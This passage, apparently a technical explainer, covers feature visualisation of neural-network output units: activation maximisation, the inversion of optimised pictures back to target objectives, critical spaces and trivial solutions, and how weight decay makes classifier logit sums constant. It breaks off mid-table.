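# Critical spaces and trivial solutions in feature visualisation of neural network output units

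## How pictures of output units are made

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks a unit or combination of units in a trained network and runs an optimisation to construct an input that strongly activates it. For a network that takes images, the result is a picture, which people inspect for clues to what the network has learned.

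Take CaffeNet, an image classifier that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. Its last layer holds one output unit per class, and for any given image each output unit takes a value, the logit of its class. A high logit on the "bell pepper" unit counts as evidence for a bell pepper. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, use this unit to show the procedure in its barest form:

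1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the bell pepper logit.
3. Differentiate the logit with respect to the input. This gives, for every colour value of every pixel, the rate at which the logit would rise if that value rose.
4. Move all the values a small distance in the direction of those rates.
5. Go back to step 2 with the altered image, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or once the logit is high enough.

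The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes. If $v$ stands for the numbers that make up the image, $\ell$ for the logit and $\varepsilon$ for the step size, each round replaces $v$ by $v + \varepsilon\,\partial \ell/\partial v$. For example, take an image with only two pixels, with values 0.2 and 0.5, and a logit equal to three times the first plus the second. The logit is 1.1, and its derivatives with respect to the pixels are 3 and 1. A step of size 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.5 and 0.6, which raises the logit to 2.1. In a real network the derivatives depend on the image, so the loop has to recompute them every round.

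CaffeNet classifies the finished image as a bell pepper and the unit is highly active, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Most later versions of the method therefore add a regulariser, a penalty or other restriction that steers the search towards images people can interpret.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the procedure under the name activation maximisation and applied it to hidden units of networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to the output units of an ImageNet classifier, starting from an all-zero image instead of noise and adding the average training image to the result.

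The method is still in use, and its core loop has changed little. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) ran it for 1,000 steps on the ladybug, monarch butterfly and pineapple units of three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, a newer kind of network that handles an image as a sequence of patches. In pathology, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) made a picture for each of nine tissue classes and eleven cancer classes. Each picture started from a random image and took 8,192 rounds.

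### Logits and probabilities

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because adding 5 to every logit multiplies every power by the same factor, which the division cancels.

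One can make a picture of the first class by maximising either its logit or its probability, but the probability can rise because the other logits fall. If the first logit stays at 2 and the others fall to 0 and −1, the first probability rises to 0.84, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the logit, so that the optimisation would concentrate on that class. Zhu and Cangelosi do the same, as do Gustav and colleagues.

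### Responses, objectives and realisations

The method can be applied to combinations of units as well as to single units. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Reinbold and Westermann, 2020), which introduced trivial solutions and critical spaces, uses terms that cover both.

The *feature response* $y$ is the list of values that the units under study take for one input. If the units stand for castle, candle and piano, an image might produce $y = (4, 3, 1)$. In hidden layers, Reinbold and Westermann first pool many neurons into one value per feature, while in a classification layer each output unit is its own feature. The *target objective* $x$ is a list of weights, one per unit, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The combined response $x^T y$ is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by its weight. The simplest version of the method maximises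 this number. The *realisation* of $x$ is the input that the optimisation returns for it.

The weights $(1, 0, 0)$ pick out the castle unit alone. This objective is usually written $e_1$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The weights $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ count the castle and candle units equally and give the response above a score of about 5. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture made by activating CaffeNet's castle and candle units together, which resembles a castle on fire. Weights can also be negative. The same survey suggests raising the "impala" unit while lowering the "hartebeest" unit, with weights $(0.71, -0.71)$, to see how a network separates these two similar antelopes.

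Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe this geometrically in *Feature Visualization* (2017), with single units as the axes of a space and every combination of units as a direction in it. Recent work routinely uses such directions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the sum of the activations of several neurons that contribute to a prediction, which gives each neuron equal weight. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes a direction that represents a concept, such as "boat" or "horse", and optimises an image until the network's activations point in that direction.

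### Derivatives of many units at once

For a combination of units the optimisation needs the derivatives of all of them. The Jacobian, $Dy$, is the matrix that holds these derivatives, with one row per unit and one column per number in the input. Go back to the two-pixel image, call its pixels $a$ and $b$, and let there be two units with values $3a + b$ and $5 - 3a - b$. The Jacobian is

$$Dy = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

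The change in an objective's combined response with respect to the pixels is $x^T Dy$, the sum of the rows of $Dy$, each multiplied by the weight of its unit. The objective $e_1 = (1, 0)$ gives $(3, 1)$, so both pixels affect the response. The objective $(0.71, 0.71)$ gives $(0, 0)$, because the two units add up to 5 whatever the pixel values are.

Weight vectors that give zero in this way make up the *co-kernel* of the matrix. Here the co-kernel consists of $(1, 1)$ and all its multiples. This toy network is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every image. In a real network the Jacobian changes with the input, so a weight vector may lie in the co-kernel at one image but not at another.

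Exact zeros are rare in practice, because computers round and optimisations stop slightly short of the exact optimum. If the bottom right entry were −0.9 instead of −1, no weight vector of length 1 would give exactly zero, but $(0.70, 0.71)$ would come very close. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, measures how close. It gives a set of unit-length weight vectors at right angles to one another, called the left-singular vectors, and pairs each with a singular value, which is the length of the result when that vector multiplies the matrix from the left. The altered matrix has singular values of about 4.45 and 0.07, and $(0.70, 0.71)$ is the left-singular vector for 0.07. The left-singular vector with the smallest singular value is therefore the objective whose combined response changes least, per unit of weight, when the input changes slightly.

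### From the picture back to the objective

Reinbold and Westermann pose the problem in reverse. Given a finished picture, which target objective produced it? Their reason for wanting an answer is the comparison of networks. One could make a picture for a unit in one network, invert it in a second network, and so find the combination of units there that shares the same picture. (Their own experiments stay within one network at a time.)

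Feeding a picture to the network and seeing which unit is most active often fails to identify the unit the picture was optimised for. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image optimised for the "hartebeest" unit is likely to also strongly excite the "impala" unit, since the animals look alike, and nothing guarantees that the target is the most active unit in its layer. Erhan and colleagues had checked for this in 2009 by feeding each unit's optimal pattern back in and recording all the other units. They found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own unit, but only after a normalisation to discount units that are active for very many patterns. Their networks were also far smaller than CaffeNet.

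Reinbold and Westermann give the example of a picture of stripes and a network with two units, a stripe detector and a cross detector. A cross more or less contains stripes, so the picture may excite both units equally, and activity alone would assign it to both. A picture of crosses would excite the cross detector more strongly, but not the stripe detector. They propose that an input should represent the units that no other input could excite more strongly. By that standard, the picture of stripes represents only the stripe detector.

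If a picture is a maximum for its objective $x$, no small change to the picture raises the combined response, so $x^T Dy = 0$ at that picture. In other words, the objective lies in the co-kernel of the Jacobian $Dy$ there. Suppose that, for the stripes picture, both detectors take the value 5, and the Jacobian has the row $(0, 0)$ for the stripe detector and $(2, 1)$ for the cross detector. The feature response then points along $(0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the two units. The co-kernel contains the correct objective, $(1, 0)$, which is the stripe detector alone.

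Since real pictures are only roughly optimal, Reinbold and Westermann search for the unit-length objective whose gradient at the picture is smallest. Up to a correction that depends on the exact form of the objective function, this is the left-singular vector with the smallest singular value. Even in theory, the method requires the picture to be close to a true optimum. Different objectives can also lead to the same picture, in which case the method can at best find the most likely candidate.

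### Trivial solutions and uninformative pictures

The calculation goes wrong if some objective has a zero gradient at *every* input. For the pair of units that always add up to 5, the objective $(0.71, 0.71)$ passes the test for an optimum at the stripes picture, at a photograph of a dog and at pure noise, so an inversion may return it whatever the true objective was. Reinbold and Westermann call such an objective a trivial solution. Their simplest example is a dead neuron, a unit whose value is the same for every input. Its row in the Jacobian is all zeros, so its objective $e_i$ passes the test everywhere.

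Whether an objective has a trivial solution depends on the objective and the network, so one can establish it without making any pictures. An individual picture is uninformative when the starting image, the regulariser or the optimiser, rather than the unit, determined how it looks.

A trivial solution leads to uninformative pictures. When the basic loop runs on a dead unit, every rate is zero, so the starting noise comes out unchanged. The set-up of Simonyan and colleagues starts from zero and adds the average training image at the end, so a dead unit would produce that average image. Someone who did not know how the picture was made could mistake it for a faint but real finding.

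The converse does not hold, because a picture can reveal little about a unit even when the objective is not trivial. The bell pepper objective is not trivial, since its logit rises readily, yet a run that stops after two steps returns little more than its starting noise. A heavy enough penalty on contrast would return a flat grey square for any unit. Harder cases arise when the regulariser is a network trained to generate realistic images. Both Nguyen and colleagues and *Feature Visualization* warn that it may then be unclear whether a detail in the picture comes from the generator or from the network under study.

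An unrecognisable picture can still be informative in this sense. The bell pepper noise is hard for people to read, but it came from the unit's own derivatives and does excite the unit. Strong responses also need careful interpretation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, and the optimised image activates the model's face area roughly four times as strongly as a photograph of a face does. The paper adds that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

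Uninformative pictures and trivial solutions also call for different remedies. If the objective is sound, a longer run or a lighter penalty may fix an uninformative picture. A trivial solution is an objective that no image can affect, so the only remedy is to remove it from the set of objectives under consideration. The critical space is what remains after removing all such directions. It is a subspace of objective space, not a region of images. In Reinbold and Westermann's experiments on a ten-class classifier, an image consists of 3,072 numbers, while each point in the critical space is an objective consisting of ten weights.

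## The algebra of critical spaces and trivial solutions

Inverting a picture requires knowing the score that the optimisation maximised. The combined response $x^T y$ is the simplest such score. Reinbold and Westermann use a family of scores that includes it:

$$S_x(y) = x^T y\left(\frac{x^T y}{\|y\|}\right)^k$$

Here $\|y\|$ is the length of the feature response, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because $x$ has length 1, the fraction in brackets is the cosine $q$ of the angle between $x$ and $y$. It equals 1 when the feature response points in the same direction as the objective and 0 when the two are at right angles. The cosine exponent $k$ is a whole number that sets how heavily the score weights the direction of the response relative to its size. When $k = 0$, the bracket drops out and only the combined response remains.

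If the response for castle, candle and piano is $(4, 3, 1)$ and the objective is $e_1$, the combined response is 4 and the cosine is 0.78, so with $k = 2$ the score is 2.46. An image with the response $(4, 0, 0)$ has the same combined response but scores 4, because its cosine is 1. A higher $k$ therefore favours images that excite the target units and leave the others near zero.

This kind of score was already in use. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps the combinations of activations that occur in an image classifier, multiplied the combined response by a power of the cosine to put more emphasis on the angle. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, set the exponent to 4. They also explain that the cosine alone would not be enough for their purpose because it ignores size, so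 the optimisation could settle on an image that barely excites any of the units.

### The gradient

At a peak the gradient of the score is zero, so the inversion starts from a formula for that gradient. The derivative of $x^T y$ with respect to $y$ is $x$. The derivative of the cosine is $(x - q\bar y)/\|y\|$, where $\bar y = y/\|y\|$ is the feature response scaled to length 1. The product rule then gives

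$$\nabla_y S_x = q^k x + k q^k (x - q\bar y) = (k+1)\,q^k\left(x - \tfrac{k}{k+1}\,q\bar y\right).$$

Since $q\bar y$ equals $\bar y \bar y^T x$, the last bracket is a matrix multiplied by $x$:

$$Z_k(y) = \mathrm{Id} - \frac{k}{k+1}\,\frac{y y^T}{\|y\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The chain rule carries the derivative back from the units to the numbers that make up the input:

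$$\nabla S_x = (k+1)\,q^k\,x^T Z_k(y)\,Dy.$$

The matrix $Z_k$ scales the component of $x$ along the feature response by $1/(k+1)$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. When $k = 0$, $Z_k$ is the identity and the formula reduces to $x^T Dy$.

In the stripes picture, for example, both detectors had the value 5, and the Jacobian had the rows $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. With $k = 0$, the objective that gives a zero gradient is $(1, 0)$, the stripe detector alone. With $k = 2$, it is $(0.89, 0.45)$. Under that objective, exciting the cross detector a little more would raise the combined response but also turn the feature response away from the objective, and the two effects cancel. The objective recovered from a picture and its derivatives therefore depends on $k$, and inverting with the wrong $k$ gives the wrong objective.

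### Why the factor $q^k$ can go

The gradient is zero if $x^T Z_k\,Dy$ is zero. For $k$ of 1 or more, it is also zero if $q$ is zero, which happens whenever $x^T y = 0$, and the score is then zero too. If $k$ is odd, the score is never negative, so this is a minimum. If $k$ is even, the score has the same sign as $x^T y$ and can rise or fall from zero, so this is a saddle point. Neither is useful for feature visualisation, which looks for maxima.

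For a classifier with ten output units, the objectives orthogonal to the feature response fill nine of the ten dimensions of objective space. Each has a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the picture, so an inversion that minimised the whole gradient would immediately find one of them. Reinbold and Westermann count these objectives among the trivial solutions, although they differ from picture to picture. Dropping the factor $(k+1)q^k$ from the gradient removes the problem. A maximum with a score above zero has a nonzero $q$, so it still satisfies the remaining condition, $x^T Z_k\,Dy = 0$.

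Without the factor, the expression is also linear in $x$, so we can solve for $x$ directly. Dropping the factor also helps on real pictures, where no gradient is exactly zero, because a small cosine alone no longer makes an objective's gradient small.

### Solving for the objective

Write $M$ for the matrix $Z_k(y)\,Dy$. The task is to find the unit-length $x$ for which $x^T M$ is shortest.

For ten output units, the singular value decomposition of $M$ supplies ten left-singular vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \le \dots \le \sigma_{10}$. Because the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every objective is a mixture $x = c_1 u_1 + \dots + c_{10} u_{10}$ in which the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The squared length of the gradient is then

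$$\|x^T M\|^2 = c_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \dots + c_{10}^2\sigma_{10}^2.$$

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values. It is smallest when all the weight falls on the smallest value, so the solution is $u_1$ or its negative, and no step-by-step search is needed. The computation takes one forward pass through the network to get $y$, one backward pass per unit to get $Dy$, and an eigenvalue decomposition of the ten-by-ten matrix $MM^T$.

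The solution is unique only if $\sigma_1$ is clearly smaller than $\sigma_2$. Trivial solutions cause ties in which both are zero, so every linear combination of $u_1$ and $u_2$ fits perfectly and rounding error determines which one the computer returns.

### Directions that no input can change

Suppose a weight vector $w$ satisfies $w^T Dy = 0$ at every input. Take $k = 0$ and a picture that is optimal for $x$. Then $x + w$, $x - 3w$ and $w$ all have zero gradient at that picture, and the decomposition does not distinguish between them.

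Removing the whole co-kernel of the picture's Jacobian would not help, because the true objective lies in it as well. Reinbold and Westermann remove only the vectors that the co-kernels at all inputs have in common. The critical space is everything at right angles to those shared vectors:

$$C = \Big(\bigcap_{I} \operatorname{coker} Dy_I\Big)^{\perp}$$

Here $I$ runs over all inputs, and the sign $\perp$ stands for the orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors at right angles to a given set. (In practice they estimate $C$ from a sample of pictures.)

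$C$, which is a set of weight vectors rather than images, can also be described using the columns of the Jacobians. Each column lists how fast the outputs change when one number in the input changes. A weight vector lies in a Jacobian's co-kernel if it is at right angles to every column. The vectors that all the co-kernels share are therefore at right angles to every column of every Jacobian, and $C$, their orthogonal complement, is the span of all these columns. It consists of the directions in which a small change to some input can move the outputs, together with all combinations of those directions.

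It follows that an objective $w$ at right angles to $C$ has the same linear score $w^T y$ for every input. If any image is gradually changed into any other, the outputs always move in a direction in $C$, so $w^T y$ does not change and both images have the same score. The converse also holds, since a constant score has a zero gradient everywhere. A network that uses ReLUs (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) has kinks where no derivative exists. The argument still holds, because the network's outputs are continuous and a straight path between two images crosses only a finite number of kinks.

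The argument needs a connected input space, one in which a continuous path joins any two inputs. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form such a space. If part of the input can only be −1 or 1, as with a mask that marks which pixels belong to an object, the space splits into separate pieces, and $w^T y$ could take a different value on each. One of the networks that Reinbold and Westermann study has such a mask. They either fix it at 1 or let it vary continuously between −1 and 1, and both choices make the input space connected.

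The critical space leaves out only combinations that no input can change, a much narrower set than those that no input can raise. Hamblin and colleagues give a toy example in which, for an input $x$, a feature called "pointy" has the value $x$ and a feature called "rounded" has the value $-x$. The two values always add up to zero, so equal weights on both make a trivial objective. Hamblin and colleagues then tested pairs of real neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by optimising images for sixty different mixtures of each pair. One pair responded to gratings of opposite orientation, and images that excited both neurons at once were very hard to find. The optimisation did not have this difficulty with the other combinations of signs, including the one in which both values are negative. The sum of the two neurons' values therefore varies from image to image, so equal weights on the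 pair are not a trivial objective, even though the optimisation can hardly raise both together.

### An example with three logits

A network with one input number $t$ and three logits is small enough to work through by hand. Let the logits be

$$y(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ -\cos t - \sin t)$$

and let $k = 0$. The three always add up to zero. The Jacobian has a single column, $(-\sin t,\ \cos t,\ \sin t - \cos t)$.

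Logit 1 peaks at $t = 0$, so this is the realisation of $e_1$. The Jacobian there is $(0, 1, -1)$, and its product with a weight vector is zero whenever the second and third weights are equal. This holds for $e_1$, $(1, 1, 1)$ and every linear combination of them. One such combination is $(0, -0.71, -0.71)$, which gives logit 1 no weight and is therefore orthogonal to $e_1$. It is still a valid answer, because its score is $0.71\cos t$, which also peaks at $t = 0$. In this network, lowering logits 2 and 3 together is equivalent to raising logit 1.

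Logit 2 peaks at $t = \pi/2$, where the Jacobian is $(-1, 0, 1)$. The first and third weights must be equal there, so the solutions are the linear combinations of $e_2$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. The only vectors that solve the problem at both peaks are the multiples of $(1, 1, 1)$. These also solve it at every other $t$, so they are the trivial solutions. The critical space is the plane of weight vectors whose entries sum to zero.

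Go back to $t = 0$ and allow only objectives in $C$. The second and third weights must be equal, and all three must add up to zero. Apart from its sign, only one unit-length vector meets both conditions:

$$\frac{(2, -1, -1)}{\sqrt 6} \approx (0.82,\ -0.41,\ -0.41).$$

This is the projection of $e_1$ onto $C$, rescaled to length 1. It is 35.3 degrees from $e_1$, but this angle is not an error that a better method could reduce. This objective's score is $1.22\cos t$, a fixed multiple of logit 1, so it ranks all inputs exactly as $e_1$ does.

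The gap between $e_i$ and its projection is smaller for networks with more classes. If $(1, \dots, 1)$ is the only trivial direction and there are $n$ output units, the sine of the angle between them is $1/\sqrt n$, so the angle is 18.4 degrees for ten classes and 1.8 degrees for a thousand. But an objective that weights all the classes equally projects to zero.

### The constraint when $k$ is above zero

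For $k = 0$, Reinbold and Westermann require $x$ to lie in $C$. For higher $k$, they require $Z_k(y)\,x$ to lie in $C$, because this vector multiplies the Jacobian and any part of it outside $C$ adds nothing to the gradient. If the constraint applied to $x$ instead, some objectives would have a small gradient only because part of their $Z_k(y)\,x$ fell outside $C$.

Suppose the castle, candle and piano logits always add up to 8, so that $C$ again consists of the vectors whose entries add up to zero, and that an image has the response $(4, 3, 1)$. The objective $(0.71, 0, -0.71)$ lies in $C$, but with $k = 2$, $Z_2$ turns it into $(0.49, -0.16, -0.76)$, whose entries add up to −0.44. The Jacobian cancels the part of this vector that points along $(1, 1, 1)$.

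The objectives that pass the test trivially also change with the image. At this image, the objective $(0.73, 0.60, 0.34)$ has zero gradient in any network with such logits, because $Z_2$ maps it to a multiple of $(1, 1, 1)$.

Optimising an image for the direction $(1, 1, 1)$ has an effect only when $k$ is above zero. Scaled to length 1, the direction has a combined response of 4.62 for every image, but its score with $k = 2$ is $4.62^3/\|y\|^2$, which rises as the feature response $y$ gets shorter. The optimisation would therefore push the three logits towards equal values and produce an image for which the network gives the three classes similar probabilities.

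To impose the constraint, Reinbold and Westermann multiply a basis of $C$ by the inverse of $Z_k$, which always exists and equals $\mathrm{Id} + k\,\bar y \bar y^T$. The result is a basis of the allowed objectives, which they replace with a matrix $U$ whose orthonormal columns span the same subspace. Every $x = U\sigma$ then satisfies the constraint, and the remaining problem is the same as before with $U^T Z_k\,Dy$ in place of $M$. If $C$ has nine dimensions, the decomposition yields the nine entries of $\sigma$, and $U\sigma$ gives the ten weights of the objective.

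### What the inversion cannot recover

Even with a perfect optimum and a perfectly known $C$, the inversion returns the vector obtained by multiplying $x$ by $Z_k$, projecting the product onto $C$, multiplying by the inverse of $Z_k$ and rescaling to length 1. It therefore cannot recover the part of $x$ that the projection removes.

The lost part lies in $Z_k^{-1}(C^\perp)$, the set of vectors that $Z_k$ maps into the complement of $C$. Reinbold and Westermann write it as $(Z_k^{-1}C)^\perp$, which does not follow from their formula for the recovered objective. The two sets are equal if $k = 0$ or if the feature response lies in $C$, as it does in the example with three logits.

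With $k = 0$, the loss does not change which image is best, because adding a trivial direction to the objective changes every image's score by the same amount. With a higher $k$, the only guarantee is that both objectives have zero gradient at this image. They can differ at other images because $Z_k$ depends on the feature response, so a new run for the recovered objective could end at a different image.

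The sign of $x$ is also missing, because $x$ and $-x$ give gradients of the same length. For odd $k$, the two have identical scores at every image, so nothing could distinguish them. For even $k$, one score is the negative of the other, so a peak for $x$ is a low point for $-x$. Checking whether small changes to the image lower the score would then determine the sign.

As $k$ grows, the recovered objective tends to the feature response. $Z_k$ shrinks the part along $y$ to $1/(k+1)$ of its size, so the gradient for the objective $\bar y$ approaches zero. For the stripes picture, the recovered objective is $(1, 0)$ at $k = 0$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ at $k = 2$ and $(0.77, 0.64)$ at $k = 10$, and it approaches $(0.71, 0.71)$. Reinbold and Westermann regard this as consistent, because a higher $k$ also makes feature visualisation push the response closer to the objective. But it also means that at very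 high $k$ the inversion adds little to a simple reading of the activations.

*Probing the Probes* maximises only the cosine, which corresponds to this limit. The gradient of the cosine is $x^T(\mathrm{Id} - \bar y \bar y^T)\,Dy / \|y\|$, which is zero when $x = \bar y$ for any image, including a photograph or random noise. Inverting such a picture by looking for a zero gradient would therefore reveal only the feature response.

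### Whether a picture is really an optimum

All of this assumes that the realisation is a local maximum, or close to one, which the usual ways of running feature visualisation do not guarantee. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the problem is non-convex, so the score can have many separate peaks and flat stretches. The usual stopping rules, a step limit or an activation threshold, do not check whether the gradient has vanished.

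A picture can have nearly the highest possible response and still give a noticeably wrong inversion, because responses change slowly near a peak while the direction of the Jacobian changes steadily. In the example with three logits, stopping at $t = 0.1$ instead of $t = 0$ leaves logit 1 at 99.5% of its maximum, but the recovered objective is 5.2 degrees away from $(2, -1, -1)/\sqrt 6$. Stopping at $t = 0.5$ leaves the logit at 88% of its maximum and the recovered objective 33 degrees off.

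In some networks, an output unit may have no maximum. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for classifiers built from ReLUs and under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the probability of some class as close to 1 as one likes, because the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded, but it shows that bounds or penalties have to create a maximum when the network has none.

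A similar problem follows from an identity in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019). In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the image doubles every output, and each output equals the dot product of the image and the output's gradient with respect to the pixels. A logit is therefore zero, and cannot be high, at any image where its gradient is zero. The cosine term does not change this, because doubling the image also doubles $S_x$.

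With biases, each output is the sum of the gradient term and a bias term. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies the identity to each class separately, so it also holds for weighted sums of logits. At an exact optimum with $k = 0$ and no limit on the pixels, the whole combined response must therefore come from the biases. This is possible in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret treat the running averages in batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, as biases, and found that these are often much larger than ordinary biases. The DenseNet classifier that Reinbold and Westermann use has such layers.

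The shape of a peak also affects whether the gradient is small near it. Hein and colleagues describe how a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and inside each one the outputs are linear functions plus a constant. With $k = 0$, the gradient of the score is constant throughout a region, so a sharp peak can only lie on a border between regions or at the edge of the pixel range. The function $1 - |t|$, which two ReLUs can produce, peaks at $t = 0$, but its slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, no matter how close to the peak it is measured. An inversion that relies on the gradient being small would miss this peak. A flat region has a zero gradient, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's example of a function that rises to 1 and then stays there. With $k$ above zero, the score can also curve within a region and have a smooth peak there. The stripes picture is such a peak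 for the objective $(0.89, 0.45)$ if the two detectors are linear around it.

The gradient need not be zero even at a true maximum, because the best image may have pixels that are as bright as the format allows. Reinbold and Westermann deal with this by optimising unbounded numbers and converting them into pixel values between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The derivatives then include the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 for a pixel at 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a pixel at 0.99. This makes the gradient small near 0 and 1 for every objective, so pixels there contribute almost nothing to the inversion. If nearly all the pixels are close to 0 or 1, the inversion can barely distinguish one objective from another.

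The method works at any local maximum, so repeated runs do not have to agree. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the final activation differed between restarts, and rounding differences on the graphics processor could send even two runs with the same starting noise along different paths. The runs may have reached different local maxima, each suitable for inversion, or some may have stopped before reaching one. The size of the gradient is a poor guide because, as Reinbold and Westermann point out, it generally does not indicate how far away the optimum is. A more direct check is to restart the optimisation from the finished picture with the same objective and see whether the picture changes. When Reinbold and Westermann did this with their own pictures, some changed substantially.

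## Why classifier outputs contain uninformative directions

Reinbold and Westermann found two trivial solutions among the output units of a ten-class image classifier. One was $(1, \dots, 1)$, the objective that weights every class equally. The other was $e_4$, the unit for class 4, which appeared only in a second network trained without images of that class. They suggest a cause for each in one sentence but report no weights that would confirm it. The cause of $(1, \dots, 1)$ follows from the standard training procedure alone.

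### Shifting every logit at once

The last layer of a classifier is linear. Let $h$ be the values of the last hidden layer, $w_i$ the weight vector of class $i$ and $b_i$ a constant for that class, so that logit $i$ is $w_i^T h + b_i$. With $n$ classes, the logits add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^n y_i = s^T h + \sum_{i=1}^n b_i, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i.$$

A classifier's logits are $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the input to the final linear layer and is the only term that depends on the image. If the class weight vectors (the rows of $W$) sum to zero, the logits have the same total for every image, so the direction $(1, \dots, 1)$ is trivial.

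The softmax probabilities do not determine $s$. Adding the same vector $c$ to all the $w_i$ changes every logit by the same amount, $c^T h$, so the probabilities stay the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms this numerically for ten classes. Across 100 random such shifts, each combined with a change of coordinates in the hidden layer, no probability changed by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

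But this invariance does not make $(1, \dots, 1)$ trivial. A classifier with a large $s$ can make exactly the same predictions as one with $s = 0$, even though its logits have a different total for each image, so something in training has to bring $s$ to zero.

### How training shrinks the sum

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $t$ the true ones, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - t$. The gradient for $W$, the matrix whose rows are the $w_i$, is then $(p - t)h^T$.

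A classifier might give a photograph of a castle logits of 2, 1 and 0 for castle, candle and piano. The predicted probabilities are then $p = (0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$ and the true ones are $t = (1, 0, 0)$, so $p - t = (-0.33, 0.24, 0.09)$. A step of gradient descent moves the castle weights towards $h$ in proportion to 0.33, and the candle and piano weights away from $h$ in proportion to 0.24 and 0.09. These movements add up to zero, so the sum of the three weight vectors does not change. The same is true for every image, because $p$ and $t$ both add up to 1, and therefore for any batch of images and any mixture of past gradients, however many images each class has.

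Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, does change the sum $s$. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies $s$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and the gradient of the loss does not counteract this shrinkage. The total squared size of the weights is that of the part that distinguishes the classes plus $\|s\|^2/n$, and this last term raises the penalty without improving any prediction. Reinbold and Westermann presume that $(1, \dots, 1)$ became trivial because training reduced the weight penalty, which the softmax's invariance allows without changing the predictions. They trained the network with weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches, so the derivation supports their explanation.

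The process is slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, plain gradient descent still has about 37% of the original sum after 100,000 steps. Momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step's movement to each new one, speeds it up. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, show that the sum then shrinks at a rate set by the roots of

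$$r^2 - (1 + \beta - \eta\lambda)\,r + \beta = 0.$$

For $\beta = 0.9$ the larger root is about 0.9999, compared with 0.99999 without momentum, so about 0.005% of the sum remains after 100,000 steps. This holds only if the decay passes through the momentum term along with the gradient. If the optimiser applies the decay directly to the weights (decoupled weight decay), momentum makes no difference and 37% remains.

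These figures also assume a constant learning rate. Zhao and colleagues, like many others, divide theirs by 10 after one third of training and again after two thirds. On that schedule, the same 100,000 steps would leave 69% of the sum if training used no momentum and 2.5% if it did.

### Measurements of the sum

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) tracked the sum directly by recording the entries of $s$, one for each hidden unit, during training. They used VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, and a reduced version of ImageNet. The entries decayed exponentially, almost exactly as predicted from the learning rate and decay strength alone, and faster with stronger decay. With a momentum of 0.99 and a decay strength of 0.005, they oscillated around zero, as predicted by the quadratic above, which has no real roots at those settings.

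Research on neural collapse also finds that the class weight vectors sum to zero. In neural collapse, which can appear late in training when a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the hidden vectors of each class cluster together and the class weight vectors spread out symmetrically. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) studies a simplified model that treats the hidden vectors as free variables. At the model's optimum with $n$ classes, all class weight vectors have the same length $\ell$, and the dot product of any two is $-\ell^2/(n-1)$. For example, three such vectors point 120 degrees apart. The vectors sum to zero for any $n$ because the squared length of their sum is $n\ell^2 - n(n-1)\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n-1} = 0$.

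The gradient argument needs much less than this. It holds from the first step of training, whether or not the network ever collapses.

It does depend on the optimiser, though. Zhao and colleagues trained about 3,900 networks and measured the size of the sum before and after training. These are their results for a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing:

| Optimiser | Where weight decay acts | Change in the size of the sum |
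|---|---|---|
| SGD | through the gradient | fell by more than 99.5% |
| SGD | directly on the weights | fell by 69% |
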